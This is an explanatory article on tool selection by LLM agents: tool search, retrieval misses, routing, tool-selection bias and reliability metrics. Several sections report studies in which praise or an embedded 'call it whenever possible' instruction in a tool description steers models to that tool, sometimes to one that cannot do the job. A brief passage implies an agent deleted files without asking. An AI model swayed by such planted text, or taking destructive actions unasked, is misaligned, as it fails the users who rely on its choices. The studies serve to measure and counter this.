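Anthropic reports that the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and supplying the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's developer page *Tool search tool*, Claude's ability to pick the right tool "degrades" beyond 30–50 available tools. An earlier version of the page said "degrades significantly", and neither version includes a measurement. The current version covers models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which probably don't all start to become less accurate at the same number of tools.

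Small open models get clearly worse as the list of tools grows. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added made-up tools to a set of 15. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with the original 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. The newer Qwen3.5-9B fell from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240.

A larger model held up better in *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 77% with 50 to 300 made-up tools. At about 494 tools, the definitions overflowed its 200,000-token window and its score dropped to zero. With compressed definitions, it scored 90% at 500 tools and 100% at 800. More tools shouldn't make a task easier, so the tests at different sizes probably weren't equally hard, and that difference could have hidden a modest decline.

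The kind of tools added may matter more than the number. *EarthVerse* (2026) tests agents on questions about natural hazards and the Earth's systems. With all 170 tools loaded, the agent scored 9.8 points lower and used 19% more tokens than with a core set of six, but its score didn't fall steadily as the catalogue grew. The researchers blame tools that did similar analyses under different assumptions, such as different units, because the agent treated their results as comparable. If they are right, adding a hundred photo-editing tools to the calendar assistant might cause fewer errors than adding two more tools for moving events.

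A model can also call the wrong tool even when it gives the right one the most attention. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its text as it produces the next token. When models with 3–32 billion parameters failed questions from the Berkeley leaderboard, they gave the most attention to the correct tool 80% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving or repeating the correct tool's definition in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjusting the models' internal processing fixed 59–91%. The chance rate implies only about five tools per question, so the experiment is weak evidence about lists of hundreds.

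### How tool search works

Tool search lets the model look up tools when it needs them instead of loading every definition at the start. Suppose the calendar assistant now has 500 tools and receives the request about Jane. With Anthropic's version, the search works like this:

1. The developer marks most of the tools as deferred. The product still sends all 500 definitions to Anthropic with every request, but Anthropic's servers keep the deferred ones out of the context window.
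2. The model starts with a search tool and the few tools that the developer chose not to defer.
3. The model writes a query, such as "update calendar event".
4. Ordinary software compares the query with the names and descriptions of the tools and their inputs. It returns up to five matches by default, though the model can ask for more.
5. The servers add the full definitions of those matches to the conversation, and the model picks one and calls it. The definitions stay in the conversation, so the model can use them again without another search.

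The software can compare the query with the tools in several ways.

| Method | How it finds a tool | A query that should find `calendar_update_event` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern matching | Looks for text that fits a pattern the model writes | `calendar.*event`, meaning "calendar" followed somewhere by "event" |
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | Ranks tools by the words they share with the query, with more weight for rare words | "update calendar event" |
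| Embeddings | Compares meanings | "reschedule meeting" |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This helps with the third query in the table, "reschedule meeting". A keyword search would miss a tool described as "Change the start time of an existing event", because the description shares no word with the query. Anthropic provides the first two methods and lets developers add their own embedding search. It also advises them to write descriptions in the words users would use. A description now has to help the search software find the tool and then help the model choose it.

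In OpenAI's version, the model starts with the name and description of each deferred tool, or of each group of tools, and looks up the longer input schemas only when needed (Caldwell and U, 2026, *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*). This takes more tokens than Anthropic's approach, but it gives the model some idea of what is available. A model with only a search tool might never look for a tool that books rooms, because it doesn't know one exists. Anthropic's remedy is a line in the system prompt that lists the kinds of tools the model can search for.

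### What tool search saves

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that tool search cut the tokens used for tool definitions by 85%. In its tests with large tool libraries, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Tool search thus removed about half of Opus 4's errors and two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and both models are now old. Its current documentation no longer lists Opus 4 as supporting tool search.

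OpenAI found no such gain with GPT-5.4. It ran 250 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, first with every tool loaded and then with tool search. Search reduced token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. Perhaps 220 tools weren't enough to reduce GPT-5.4's accuracy, or perhaps failed searches cancelled out the benefit of a shorter list. The result supports using tool search to save tokens, but not to improve accuracy on newer models.

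The size of the saving depends heavily on what is counted.

| Test | What fell | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, five services | Tokens for definitions | 85% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | All tokens | 47% |
| Caldwell and U, Claude models in Copilot | All tokens in a session, for the median user | 18% |
| Caldwell and U, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Copilot | The same | 9–11% |
| Partee and colleagues, two coding agents | Total bill | 13.6% |

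Tool definitions are only part of what a model processes, which explains much of the drop from 85%. Bills fall less than token counts because of caching. Partee and colleagues, who work for Arcade and were testing its product, compared tool search with a fixed list of 100 tools on office tasks in apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Search cut input tokens by 17% with OpenAI's Codex and 40% with Claude Code, but bills fell by only 5.5% and 21.8%. The Codex saving could be due to chance. Both setups completed about the same number of tasks.

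The Claude Code figure also overstates the effect of search, because in those runs Arcade's system kept large tool results out of the conversation and the fixed-list setup did not. The bill fell most, by 40%, on tasks that returned large results.

Each search adds a step in which the model has to process the whole conversation again. Codex tasks with one search used 28% less input than with the fixed list, but tasks with three searches used 32% more. On short lookups with 8–37 tools, search increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25–28 tools. Anthropic suggests considering search from 10 tools or 10,000 tokens of definitions, so a fixed list is better for the original calendar assistant.

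### When search misses the right tool

Tool search also adds a new way to fail, because the model can't choose a tool that the search didn't return. A step now succeeds only if two things go right:

chance of success = chance that search finds the tool × chance that the model then picks it

If the search finds the right tool 95% of the time and the model then chooses it 95% of the time, one step succeeds about 90% of the time, and three independent steps in a row succeed 74% of the time. The next table varies the search's success rate and keeps the model's at 95%.

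| Search finds the tool | One step succeeds | Three steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 94% | 83% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 85% | 81% | 53% |
| 65% | 62% | 24% |

Whether search improves accuracy depends on how often it finds the right tool and how well the model does without it. If the model picks correctly 85% of the time with every tool definition loaded, a search that finds the right tool 95% of the time raises success to 90%, but one that finds it 85% of the time lowers success to 81%.

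The calculation assumes that the model searches once per step and that failures are unrelated. A model that detects poor results can search again. If a second search also had a 95% chance of success, three steps would succeed 85% of the time. But a second query that uses the same words is likely to fail too.

Measured success rates for search vary widely, largely with the size of the catalogue. In Arcade's Codex tests, which had 100 tools, the first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%. Most of the misses happened because the agent didn't search for a tool it needed, and only one came from poor ranking. With the request about Jane, the agent would make the same mistake if it searched for a way to move the meeting but not for a way to send her a message.

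The same search system did much worse on ToolRet, a public benchmark with 44,453 tools. It placed every needed tool in the top ten results for 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25. *ToolSearcher* (2026) found that every method it compared became less accurate as a catalogue grew from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 16,000 tools. But such benchmarks may be too harsh. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) argues that search systems score higher when the list of correct tools is more complete.

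Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simple keyword search over 511 tools, a catalogue closer in size to that of a well-connected assistant. The tasks involved reading images. The three models that were best at searching found 87–88% of the expected tools and called 81–83%, making six or seven searches per task. These figures probably understate their success, because the expected tools came from one reference solution and other solutions could also work.

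Finding tools wasn't what limited the strongest models in that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 found almost the same share of tools, but Sonnet completed 33.7% of the tasks and Opus 48.8%. About half of the analysed failures came from misreading images. In MCP-Atlas, too, 63.3% of diagnosed failures were in reasoning rather than in tool calls, and several good models stopped too early or drew the wrong conclusion from correct results. An older benchmark, *LiveMCPBench* (2025), did identify search as the main bottleneck.

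Returning more results brings back the original problem. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), going from 10 results to 100 makes it nearly certain that the right one is included, but lowers models' accuracy by 10–16 percentage points and uses ten times as many tokens.

Better search doesn't always lead to better choices either. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) describes a system that selects 15 candidate tools and then picks the best in a second stage. On ToolRet, about 70% of its misses happened because the right tool wasn't among the 15. Switching from BM25 to embeddings raised the share of queries with the right tool among the candidates from 54.9% to 62.5%, but the share with the right final choice rose by less than one percentage point. The second stage apparently struggled with the tools that the better search had added. Improving one of the two chances in the formula therefore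 may not raise their product.

A product can also prepare for a failed search. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), software shortlisted tools for each task. The shortlists contained 65% of the needed tools when the catalogue had 200 tools and 44% when it had 2,000. If a shortlist lacked a needed tool, the agent could fall back on the full catalogue. With 2,000 tools, the agent completed 40% of tasks in an average of 223 seconds when this fallback was unlimited, and 90% in 16 seconds when it followed a fixed sequence of retries. The test had only ten tasks, but the improvement is large. An agent that worked from the full catalogue by writing programs also completed 90%, in about 6 seconds, so the shortlist did not help here.

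### Core sets, groups, skills and switches

Most products combine search with a small core of tools that are always loaded. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used tools in the core, so that common requests don't need a search. For the calendar assistant, those might be `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_message`.

GitHub cut the default tools in Copilot from 40 to 13. With the full set, the agent sometimes ignored instructions, misused tools or made needless calls. GitHub used performance data and records of which tools the agent used to choose the core set, which covers tasks such as editing files, searching code and running commands. It put the other built-in tools into four groups, including one for testing and one for the web. Each group appears to the model as a single "virtual tool" that it can open like a folder.

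Connected MCP servers could add hundreds more tools, so GitHub needed an automatic way to group them. It first had a language model sort them, but this was slow and expensive, and the model sometimes produced too many groups and left some tools out. GitHub then grouped the tools by their embeddings and used a language model only to summarize each group.

When tools are in groups, the model has to guess which group to open. GitHub gives the example "Fix this bug and merge it into the dev branch." The model would often open the search, documentation and local Git tools before it found the merge tool in the GitHub group. GitHub added a router to avoid these extra steps. The router is software that compares the request with the embeddings of all the tools and loads the most likely ones before the model starts.

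In GitHub's benchmarks, the model already had the right tool loaded 94.5% of the time with this router, 87.5% when a language model selected the tools, and 69.0% with a fixed list. GitHub describes the gain over the fixed list as 27.5 points, but its figures give 25.5. In real use, the router had loaded the tool in advance for 72% of calls in Copilot's preview version, well below the benchmark result but far above the 19% for the old method in the standard version. Together with the smaller core, these changes made responses 400 milliseconds faster on average.

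By June 2026, Copilot used tool search with recent GPT and Claude models. For Claude, GitHub began with Anthropic's search and later replaced it with its own embedding search, which runs on the user's computer. Caldwell and U report that this reduced the user error rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a relative 4% and made the median response about 1–2% faster. In Copilot's command-line version, search turns on automatically when there are enough tools, and GitHub's *Tool search* documentation describes a setting that keeps a chosen server's tools loaded.

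Skills, the files of written instructions that Cora uses, are another way to organise a large set of tools. The model starts with a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a request needs them. A skill for rescheduling meetings could name both `update_event` and `send_message`, which would make the model less likely to move the meeting without telling Jane. But the model can still load the wrong skill or fail to load one at all.

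Adding more layers may bring little benefit. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on questions about long documents. One layer of short descriptions helped when the agent had to work across many books, but a second layer never helped and sometimes badly reduced accuracy. Tools may behave differently, but developers should test nested groups of tools before relying on them.

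Users can also shorten the list themselves. In VS Code, they can switch off a whole server, a set of tools or a single tool (Fox, 2025). Fox recommends this in a guide for developers, partly because an agent with every tool available may take actions the user didn't expect. Switching tools off needs no search and removes tools that the model might confuse with the right one. But users have to predict what they will need. Someone who switched off their email connector last week could ask the assistant to move Jane's meeting and find that it can't email her to explain why.

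## Choosing between tools that do the same job

A large catalogue often contains several tools that would serve equally well. If a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo on Tuesday, the assistant may find three weather services and need only one. Tool-selection bias is a model's tendency to favour one of several equally suitable tools for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a tool's place in the list or a flattering description. This bias can leave users with a slower or more expensive service. It also matters to the companies behind the tools, because many of them charge for each call.

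### Bias or a good choice?

A model can have good reasons to choose one weather service over others. The others may cover only the United States, or the user may have asked for that one by name. A clearer description can also be a good reason if it helps the model fill in the inputs correctly. But if the model switches to another service when someone reorders the list of tools, its choice depended on the order, which has no effect on the forecast.

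Counting calls isn't enough to tell the two apart, since a service that gets 90% of them may simply be the best. Researchers therefore test models on groups of tools that all do the same job, where an unbiased model should pick each one equally often over many requests. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, a study from Oxford and Microsoft, measured how far a model's choices are from equal shares. With K tools and shares p₁ to p_K, the formula is:

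bias = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + |p₂ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

Suppose a model picks three equivalent weather services 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

| Service | Share of calls | Equal share | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 33.3% | 36.7 points |
| B | 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
| C | 10% | 33.3% | 23.3 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 73.3 points |

Half of 73.3 points is 36.7, so the bias is 0.37. This means 37 of every 100 calls would have to move from A to the other two tools to make the shares equal. A model that always picked A would score 0.67, the maximum with three tools. With five tools the maximum is 0.8, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

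The formula gives equal shares the best score. If A gave better forecasts, a model that always picked it would be making the right choice but would get the worst possible score. The score is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the tools are equivalent.

### How biased the models were

Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. The tools in each group did the same job, such as translating text or forecasting the weather. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The models received each request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once. This let the researchers apply the formula once to the tools and once to the positions in the list. The combined score is the average of the two results.

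The last two rows of the table aren't from the study. They give the scores of two imaginary models for comparison.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards positions | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
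| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| A model that always picks the same tool | 0.800 | 0 | 0.400 |
| A model that always picks the first tool | 0 | 0.800 | 0.400 |

Six of the seven real models were not much less biased than the two hypothetical ones. Models usually favoured one tool in some groups and chose by position in the others, where no tool stood out. All seven models are now old, and larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones, so today's best models may do better.

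Five of the models, including those from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, tended to favour the same tools. This means the same companies lose business from every assistant, whereas the advantages might roughly cancel out across the market if each model had its own favourites. Among the tools that converted addresses to map coordinates, some got about ten times as many calls as others.

Some of this apparent bias may be a justified preference. To form the groups, the researchers compared the tools' descriptions, had GPT-4 remove any that didn't fit, and checked the results by hand. This is good evidence that the tools in a group do the same job, but not that they do it equally well. A model that had learned during training that one service was more reliable would look biased for choosing it more often. The position scores don't have this problem, because each tool appeared equally often in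 every position.

### What makes a model favour a tool

To find out what the models were responding to, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the tool definitions with random text and used the same formula to compare the new shares with the original ones. Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their inputs shifted Gemini's choices by 0.45. Swapping only the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted them by 0.34. Changing the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

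Gemini became more biased towards particular tools when the researchers scrambled the tools' descriptions and inputs, although a model with nothing useful to read might be expected to choose more evenly. Its bias rose from 0.365 to more than 0.42, whether or not the researchers also scrambled the names. Some of its preferences must therefore come from cues that are hard for people to recognise.

The researchers also compared seven features of the 50 tools with how often models picked them. The best predictor was how close a tool's description was in meaning to the users' requests. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Favouring a close match is normally sensible, and is a bias here only because all five tools in a group could do the job. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

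Training can also affect which tool a model chooses. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one tool for identifying languages. The model picked that tool 0.6% of the time before the training and 12.8% afterward, with most of the increase coming in the first third of the training. The tool's share was still below the 20% it would have had if the model had picked every tool equally often.

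### Praise and position

Promotional words had little measurable effect in the comparison of 50 tools, but those tools differed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of any one feature hard to detect. Experiments that change a single description find much larger effects.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested how editing a tool's description affects how often models use it. The researchers gave models requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that needed one tool, along with two copies of that tool, one of which had an edited description. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

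| Added to one copy's description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A claim to be the most effective, with an instruction to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several edits at once | 12.2 | 11.2 |

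Reasoning before the call didn't prevent this. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, correctly used the copy with the first edit in 87.2% of tests and the original in none.

The first edit combines praise with an instruction, so its effect could come from either. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separates praise from other changes. In its main experiments, two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to choose between two tools whose listings differed in one respect. The praise contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share, in percentage points, averaged over both orders of the list.

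| Added to one listing | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Expert approval | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised result | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
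| A specification that someone could check | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, a tool's share rose from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. A specification did about as well as a single superlative. This may be reasonable, since a user who wants to know whether to bring an umbrella may not care about grid resolution. But it gives companies little reason to write informative descriptions instead of empty praise.

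Position also had a large effect. When the two listings were identical, a tool's share was 72 points higher in first place than in second, or about 86% against 14%. This difference isn't directly comparable with the 43 or 44 points for praise. Compared with an equal share of 50%, being first added about 36 points. For nano, praise had a stronger effect than position, since a praised tool in second place still got 98% of the choices.

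### When praise beats suitability

Choosing the better-advertised of two equal tools may not harm the user, but choosing one that can't do the job does. Wang tested whether a model would make this mistake by praising a tool that had a limit making it unsuitable for the job.

Praising a tool made no difference when its limit was a region or language. For example, when asked for a forecast for Nairobi, neither model ever picked a tool that covered only the United States. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%.

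| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Nano's choice of it, without and with praise | Mini's choice of it, without and with praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% → 80% | Not tested |
| Search 15 sources | 5 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 0% → 20% | Not tested |

Without praise, nano did no better than chance on the file task. The other tool's limit was 2 GB, so the model had to compare megabytes with gigabytes, which may explain the difficulty. In the meeting task, a calendar assistant that made this mistake would pick a tool that could invite only five of the 40 guests.

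Wang separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. The planned analysis combined them and showed a smaller rise for nano, about 13 points, which didn't meet the study's own standard for support. But the pattern reappeared for nano in applications Wang had held back for a final test, where praise raised its rate of choosing tools with too-small limits from 5% to 31%. Mini made no such errors there.

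The test on the held-back applications also confirmed the overall effect of praise, which was 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically clear effect in that smaller test. The results are provisional until independent raters finish checking whether the praise makes factual claims. They also cover only pairs of tools and two small models.

In earlier, exploratory experiments that included larger models, all five models tested chose a tool with a sales-heavy description more often than one with a neutral description, from about 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and hinted at extra abilities, and Wang chose applications where earlier runs had shown large effects. Any remedy would also need to account for the order of the tools, which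 affected models differently. When the descriptions were identical, Claude picked the second tool 79% of the time, while the others preferred the first.

### Changing what the model reads

A developer can shuffle the list of tools so that the same company doesn't always benefit from its position. This is easy to do and works whichever position a model prefers. If the shuffle changes the beginning of the prompt on every request, though, the product loses the savings from prompt caching. Shuffling once per conversation would avoid most of that loss. Shuffling doesn't stop a model from being swayed by praise in a tool's description.

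Another option is to show each tool's abilities and limits in separate fields, such as "maximum attendees: 5", instead of in a paragraph its maker wrote. Wang tested this on the tasks with numeric limits. The table shows how often nano picked the tool that could do the job.

| Format | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields | 88% | 75% |

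Listing the tools' limits in fields rather than in a paragraph helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Without praise, fields made little difference, so nano could usually compare limits written in a paragraph. With fields, removing the praise raised nano's success rate from 75% to 88%. Mini did no better with fields alone, but it reached 100% when the praise was also removed.

This makes hiding sales text from the model one of the better-supported remedies, and a directory could still show the text to people. Deciding what counts as sales text is difficult, because a model needs some of what a company writes, including when to use a tool and when not to. Fields also have to be accurate. If a tool has a stated limit of 100 attendees, someone has to check that it can invite 100, and Wang didn't test a way of doing that.

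Companies are unlikely to stop praising their tools on their own. Wang shows why with a simple model from game theory. Two equivalent tools, A and B, compete for 100 calls, and nano chooses between them. Each cell gives A's calls and then B's.

| | B's description is plain | B's description has praise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's description is plain | 50, 50 | 4, 96 |
| A's description has praise | 96, 4 | 50, 50 |

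A and B each gain 46 calls by adding praise, whatever the other does. So both add it and end up with 50 calls each, the same as if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off, here by the effort of adding the praise. Adding it is worthwhile as long as the 46 calls are worth more than that effort, and a few words of praise take almost none. If the directory removes the praise before the model chooses, the incentive disappears.

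Warnings and labels are weaker alternatives. In the exploratory experiments, a system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one of the five models, Claude. A "Sponsored" label reduced the sales-heavy tool's share of choices by 26–34 percentage points in four models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Several of these effects become uncertain once the analysis accounts for differences between applications.

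A label can also bias a model against sponsored tools. With the label, Claude picked the sales-heavy tool only about 34% of the time. Paying for promotion doesn't make a tool worse, so a model that avoids every sponsored tool may miss the best one. Labels are more useful for telling people why they are seeing a particular service.

### Choosing at random

A product can also take the final choice away from the model. Blankenstein and colleagues propose a method in which a small model lists the tools that can handle the request and ordinary code picks one at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. Perfectly random choices would score about 0.04 in a test of this size, so the method removed most of the measurable bias.

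In a separate test with eight candidate tools per request, 99.6% of the tools the small model kept were suitable. It also left out 11% of the suitable tools, which could put some companies at a disadvantage if it consistently left out the same ones. The test did not measure whether users got better answers.

Random choice ignores differences in quality. Suppose three weather services are right about rain 95%, 90% and 70% of the time. A model that chooses among them at random will get a correct forecast 85% of the time on average, which is 15 points better than always picking the worst service but 10 points worse than always picking the best. Random choice is a good policy only when the tools are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is better.

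Choosing at random is also a poor fit for tools that store things. If an assistant has two reminder apps and picks one at random each time, the user's reminders end up split between them. For these tools, the assistant should keep using the one the user already relies on, even if the other is just as good.

When tools vary in quality, a better solution is to measure it. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what it does. They suggest giving models records of each tool's past performance, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. A product could then remove unsuitable tools, prefer those with the best records and choose at random only between tools with similar records. It would still need to send some calls to new tools so that they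 could build up a record. No experiment in these studies tests such a system, and companies would have a reason to inflate their tools' records, just as they now have a reason to praise their tools in the descriptions.

### What platforms allow

These problems matter most when outside companies compete for the same request. On Google's Connected Apps Platform, for example, several companies may be able to book the same restaurant table. An assistant doesn't have to choose between calendars if the user has connected only one.

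The platform's ban on misleading descriptions, which Southern reported, clearly applies to a weather app falsely described as covering Norway. The ban may not cover "a world-class weather forecast tool", which is too vague to prove false but is the kind of phrase that worked best in Wang's experiments.

Two of Google's older marketplaces have more detailed rules. For apps that work with Gmail, Calendar and its other office products, Google bans developers from using "misleading, irrelevant or excessive keywords" to manipulate an app's ranking. Its advice for Google Play, the Android app store, comes closer to banning praise, telling developers to describe their apps with facts and avoid "deceptive claims like 'best game ever.'" People who read those listings can discount a boast. Models seem to be worse at this, which is a reason to make the rules at least as strict when a model chooses.

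Developers must submit a connected app for review before they can publish it, which also gives Google a chance to enforce its policy. Review can catch a false or boastful description, but it can't remove a model's tendency to pick the first app in a list. How much that tendency matters depends on how Google chooses between apps. *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google's launch announcement doesn't explain this. A developer whose app gets few requests therefore can't easily tell whether the cause is the app's quality, its description or its place in a list.

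## Reliability compared with fixed-feature software

Developers can test a calendar app's "Move event" button before release and expect it to keep working. They can't have the same confidence in an assistant that chooses among tools, even if it nearly always completes the task.

### What a tested button offers

A button in a calendar app runs deterministic code, and its developers can list everything it might do. A passing test result stays valid until someone changes the code or something the code depends on, such as the calendar's database.

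| | Tested button | Model choosing tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same request with the same data | The same steps | The steps can differ between runs |
| Possible actions | Developers can list them all | Developers can list the tools, but not every combination and input |
| A passed test | Holds until the code changes | Shows that the agent succeeded once |
| A mistake | Usually repeats, so developers can reproduce it | May appear in one run out of fifty |
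| A request nobody foresaw | Not possible | Often possible |

Fixed-feature software has bugs too. Suppose the button schedules a meeting an hour late whenever the clocks change between the old date and the new one. It will do this to every such meeting, so a tester can reproduce the fault, fix the code and confirm that the fix works. With an agent, adding a line to the prompt may only make a mistake less frequent, as Every found when it told Sparkle's agent to ask before deleting files.

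Some bugs in ordinary code are just as hard to reproduce, such as one that appears only when two people edit an event at the same moment. When the software has no feature for a request, the alternative to the agent is a person doing the job by hand, and people sometimes make mistakes too, such as moving the wrong meeting.

Testing an agent takes many more attempts than testing a button. If an agent moves a meeting correctly in all 20 trials, its failure rate could still be 14%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and those trials test only one request.

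### Average success and consistency

An average success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

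To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the task's pass^2 is 0.6. Its pass^5 is 0 because one attempt failed.

Two assistants can both average an 80% success rate in different ways. Assistant A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Assistant B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

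| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| All three attempts succeed | 51% | 80% |
| All five succeed | 33% | 80% |
| All ten succeed | 11% | 80% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |

Users can learn to rely on software that fails predictably. If a calendar tool always moves single meetings correctly and always fails on recurring ones, users will find this out after a few failures, move recurring meetings by hand and stop checking the others. If the tool fails unpredictably, a job that has worked ten times can still fail on the eleventh, so users have to check everything.

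B loses much of this advantage if users can't recognise the tasks it fails on. For example, if it failed whenever a guest had two email addresses on file, its failures would look random to most people. B is also no better for someone who makes five different requests picked at random, since either assistant gets all five right 33% of the time. A is better for tasks like suggesting a title for a talk, where users can easily recognise a good result and a bad one does no harm, because they can just try again.

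Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p − 1)², which is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A scores 0.36 and B scores 1. The measure is only useful alongside the success rate, because an agent that failed at everything would also score 1.

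They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because someone can catch its errors before they take effect, but unacceptable if it works unattended.

### Consistency on multi-step tasks

On three benchmarks that report both averages and consistency, real agents fall between A and B. In τ-bench's shop tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses 15 tools to handle returns, exchanges and cancellations under a written policy. CAR-bench tests in-car assistants. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to τ-bench. Its 97 banking tasks need 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. The agent starts with 14 tools and has to find up to 51 more in a set of about 700 documents. In one task, a customer who has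 lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

The last column of the table shows the result an agent would get if, like A, it had the same chance of success on every task.

| Test and agent | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if every task were equally likely to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench shop tasks, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | About 25% of 8 | 2% |
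| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% of 3 | 30% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% of 3 | 31% |
| τ-Knowledge, best results | 25.5% | 13.4% of 4 | 0.4% |

In the third column, "58% of 3" means pass^3 was 58%. Agents were far more consistent than the last column would predict, so they do some tasks dependably. But their scores fell by 9 to 36 percentage points when every attempt had to succeed. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on one attempt but five points worse over three, so a team that compared only averages could pick the less consistent model.

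Average scores have risen quickly since these tests. On the banking tasks, the best result rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's creators. By December it was 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The rise is large, although the testers may have set up their agents differently. The best agent still fails about half the time, and a 51% average could mean that it reliably completes the same half of the tasks, that it succeeds about half the time on every task, or something in between.

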